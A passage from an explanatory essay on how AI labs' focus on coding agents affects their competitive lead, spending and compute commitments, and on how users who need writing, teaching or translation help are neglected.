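A lead in coding would be worth more if it also helped a lab build its next model sooner. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and says Anthropic warns in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Companies must list possible dangers to their business in such filings, so the warning is less of a prediction than it may seem. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports from the same filing that Claude now writes 90% of its own code.

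The size of the advantage depends on the difference in speed between labs, not on the leader's speed alone. Suppose coding agents make the leader's research 1.6 times as fast and a rival's 1.3 times as fast. If the leader starts three months ahead, measured in months of unassisted progress, it will be 6.6 months ahead after a year. If agents make both labs' research 1.6 times as fast, the gap stays at three months. A lead in coding therefore adds little to a lab's overall lead when the best coding agents are similar or when labs can buy a rival's.

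The difference could be larger than public benchmarks suggest, because a lab's own researchers can use its new models before they are released. Revenue could also widen it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, much of which will have to come from coding customers. If a shortage of chips limits experiments, this spending may give a lab a longer-lasting advantage than its agents do. But it could become a serious burden if growth in coding slows, and Ramp's October data suggest it may have slowed already.

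### People who need other skills

People who use AI mainly for writing, teaching or conversation have little influence in this market. Among Ramp's customers, companies in the top 1% spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median company spends about $16. Most of the top group are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. A lab that prioritizes the customers who spend the most will hear much more from programmers than from anyone else.

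If the focus on coding harms other users mainly through neglect, they will wait longer for improvements that a lab could already have made, but their models won't usually get worse. A novelist might get a model that can build a website in an hour but still writes flat dialogue, and a speaker of a less common language might keep getting awkward translations.

Competition can help neglected groups in other ways. Prices are falling, and some careful work habits that models learn from code may improve their other work. Companies behind in coding also have a reason to compete in other areas. Meta's personal agent, Muse, attracted more attention than most of its rivals this year even though its model didn't lead the rankings. But no company has to serve these groups while the same effort would earn more in coding. A publisher or school system that wants better prose might get it sooner by paying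 for test data and expert graders, as software companies already do, than by waiting for the labs to shift their focus away from code.
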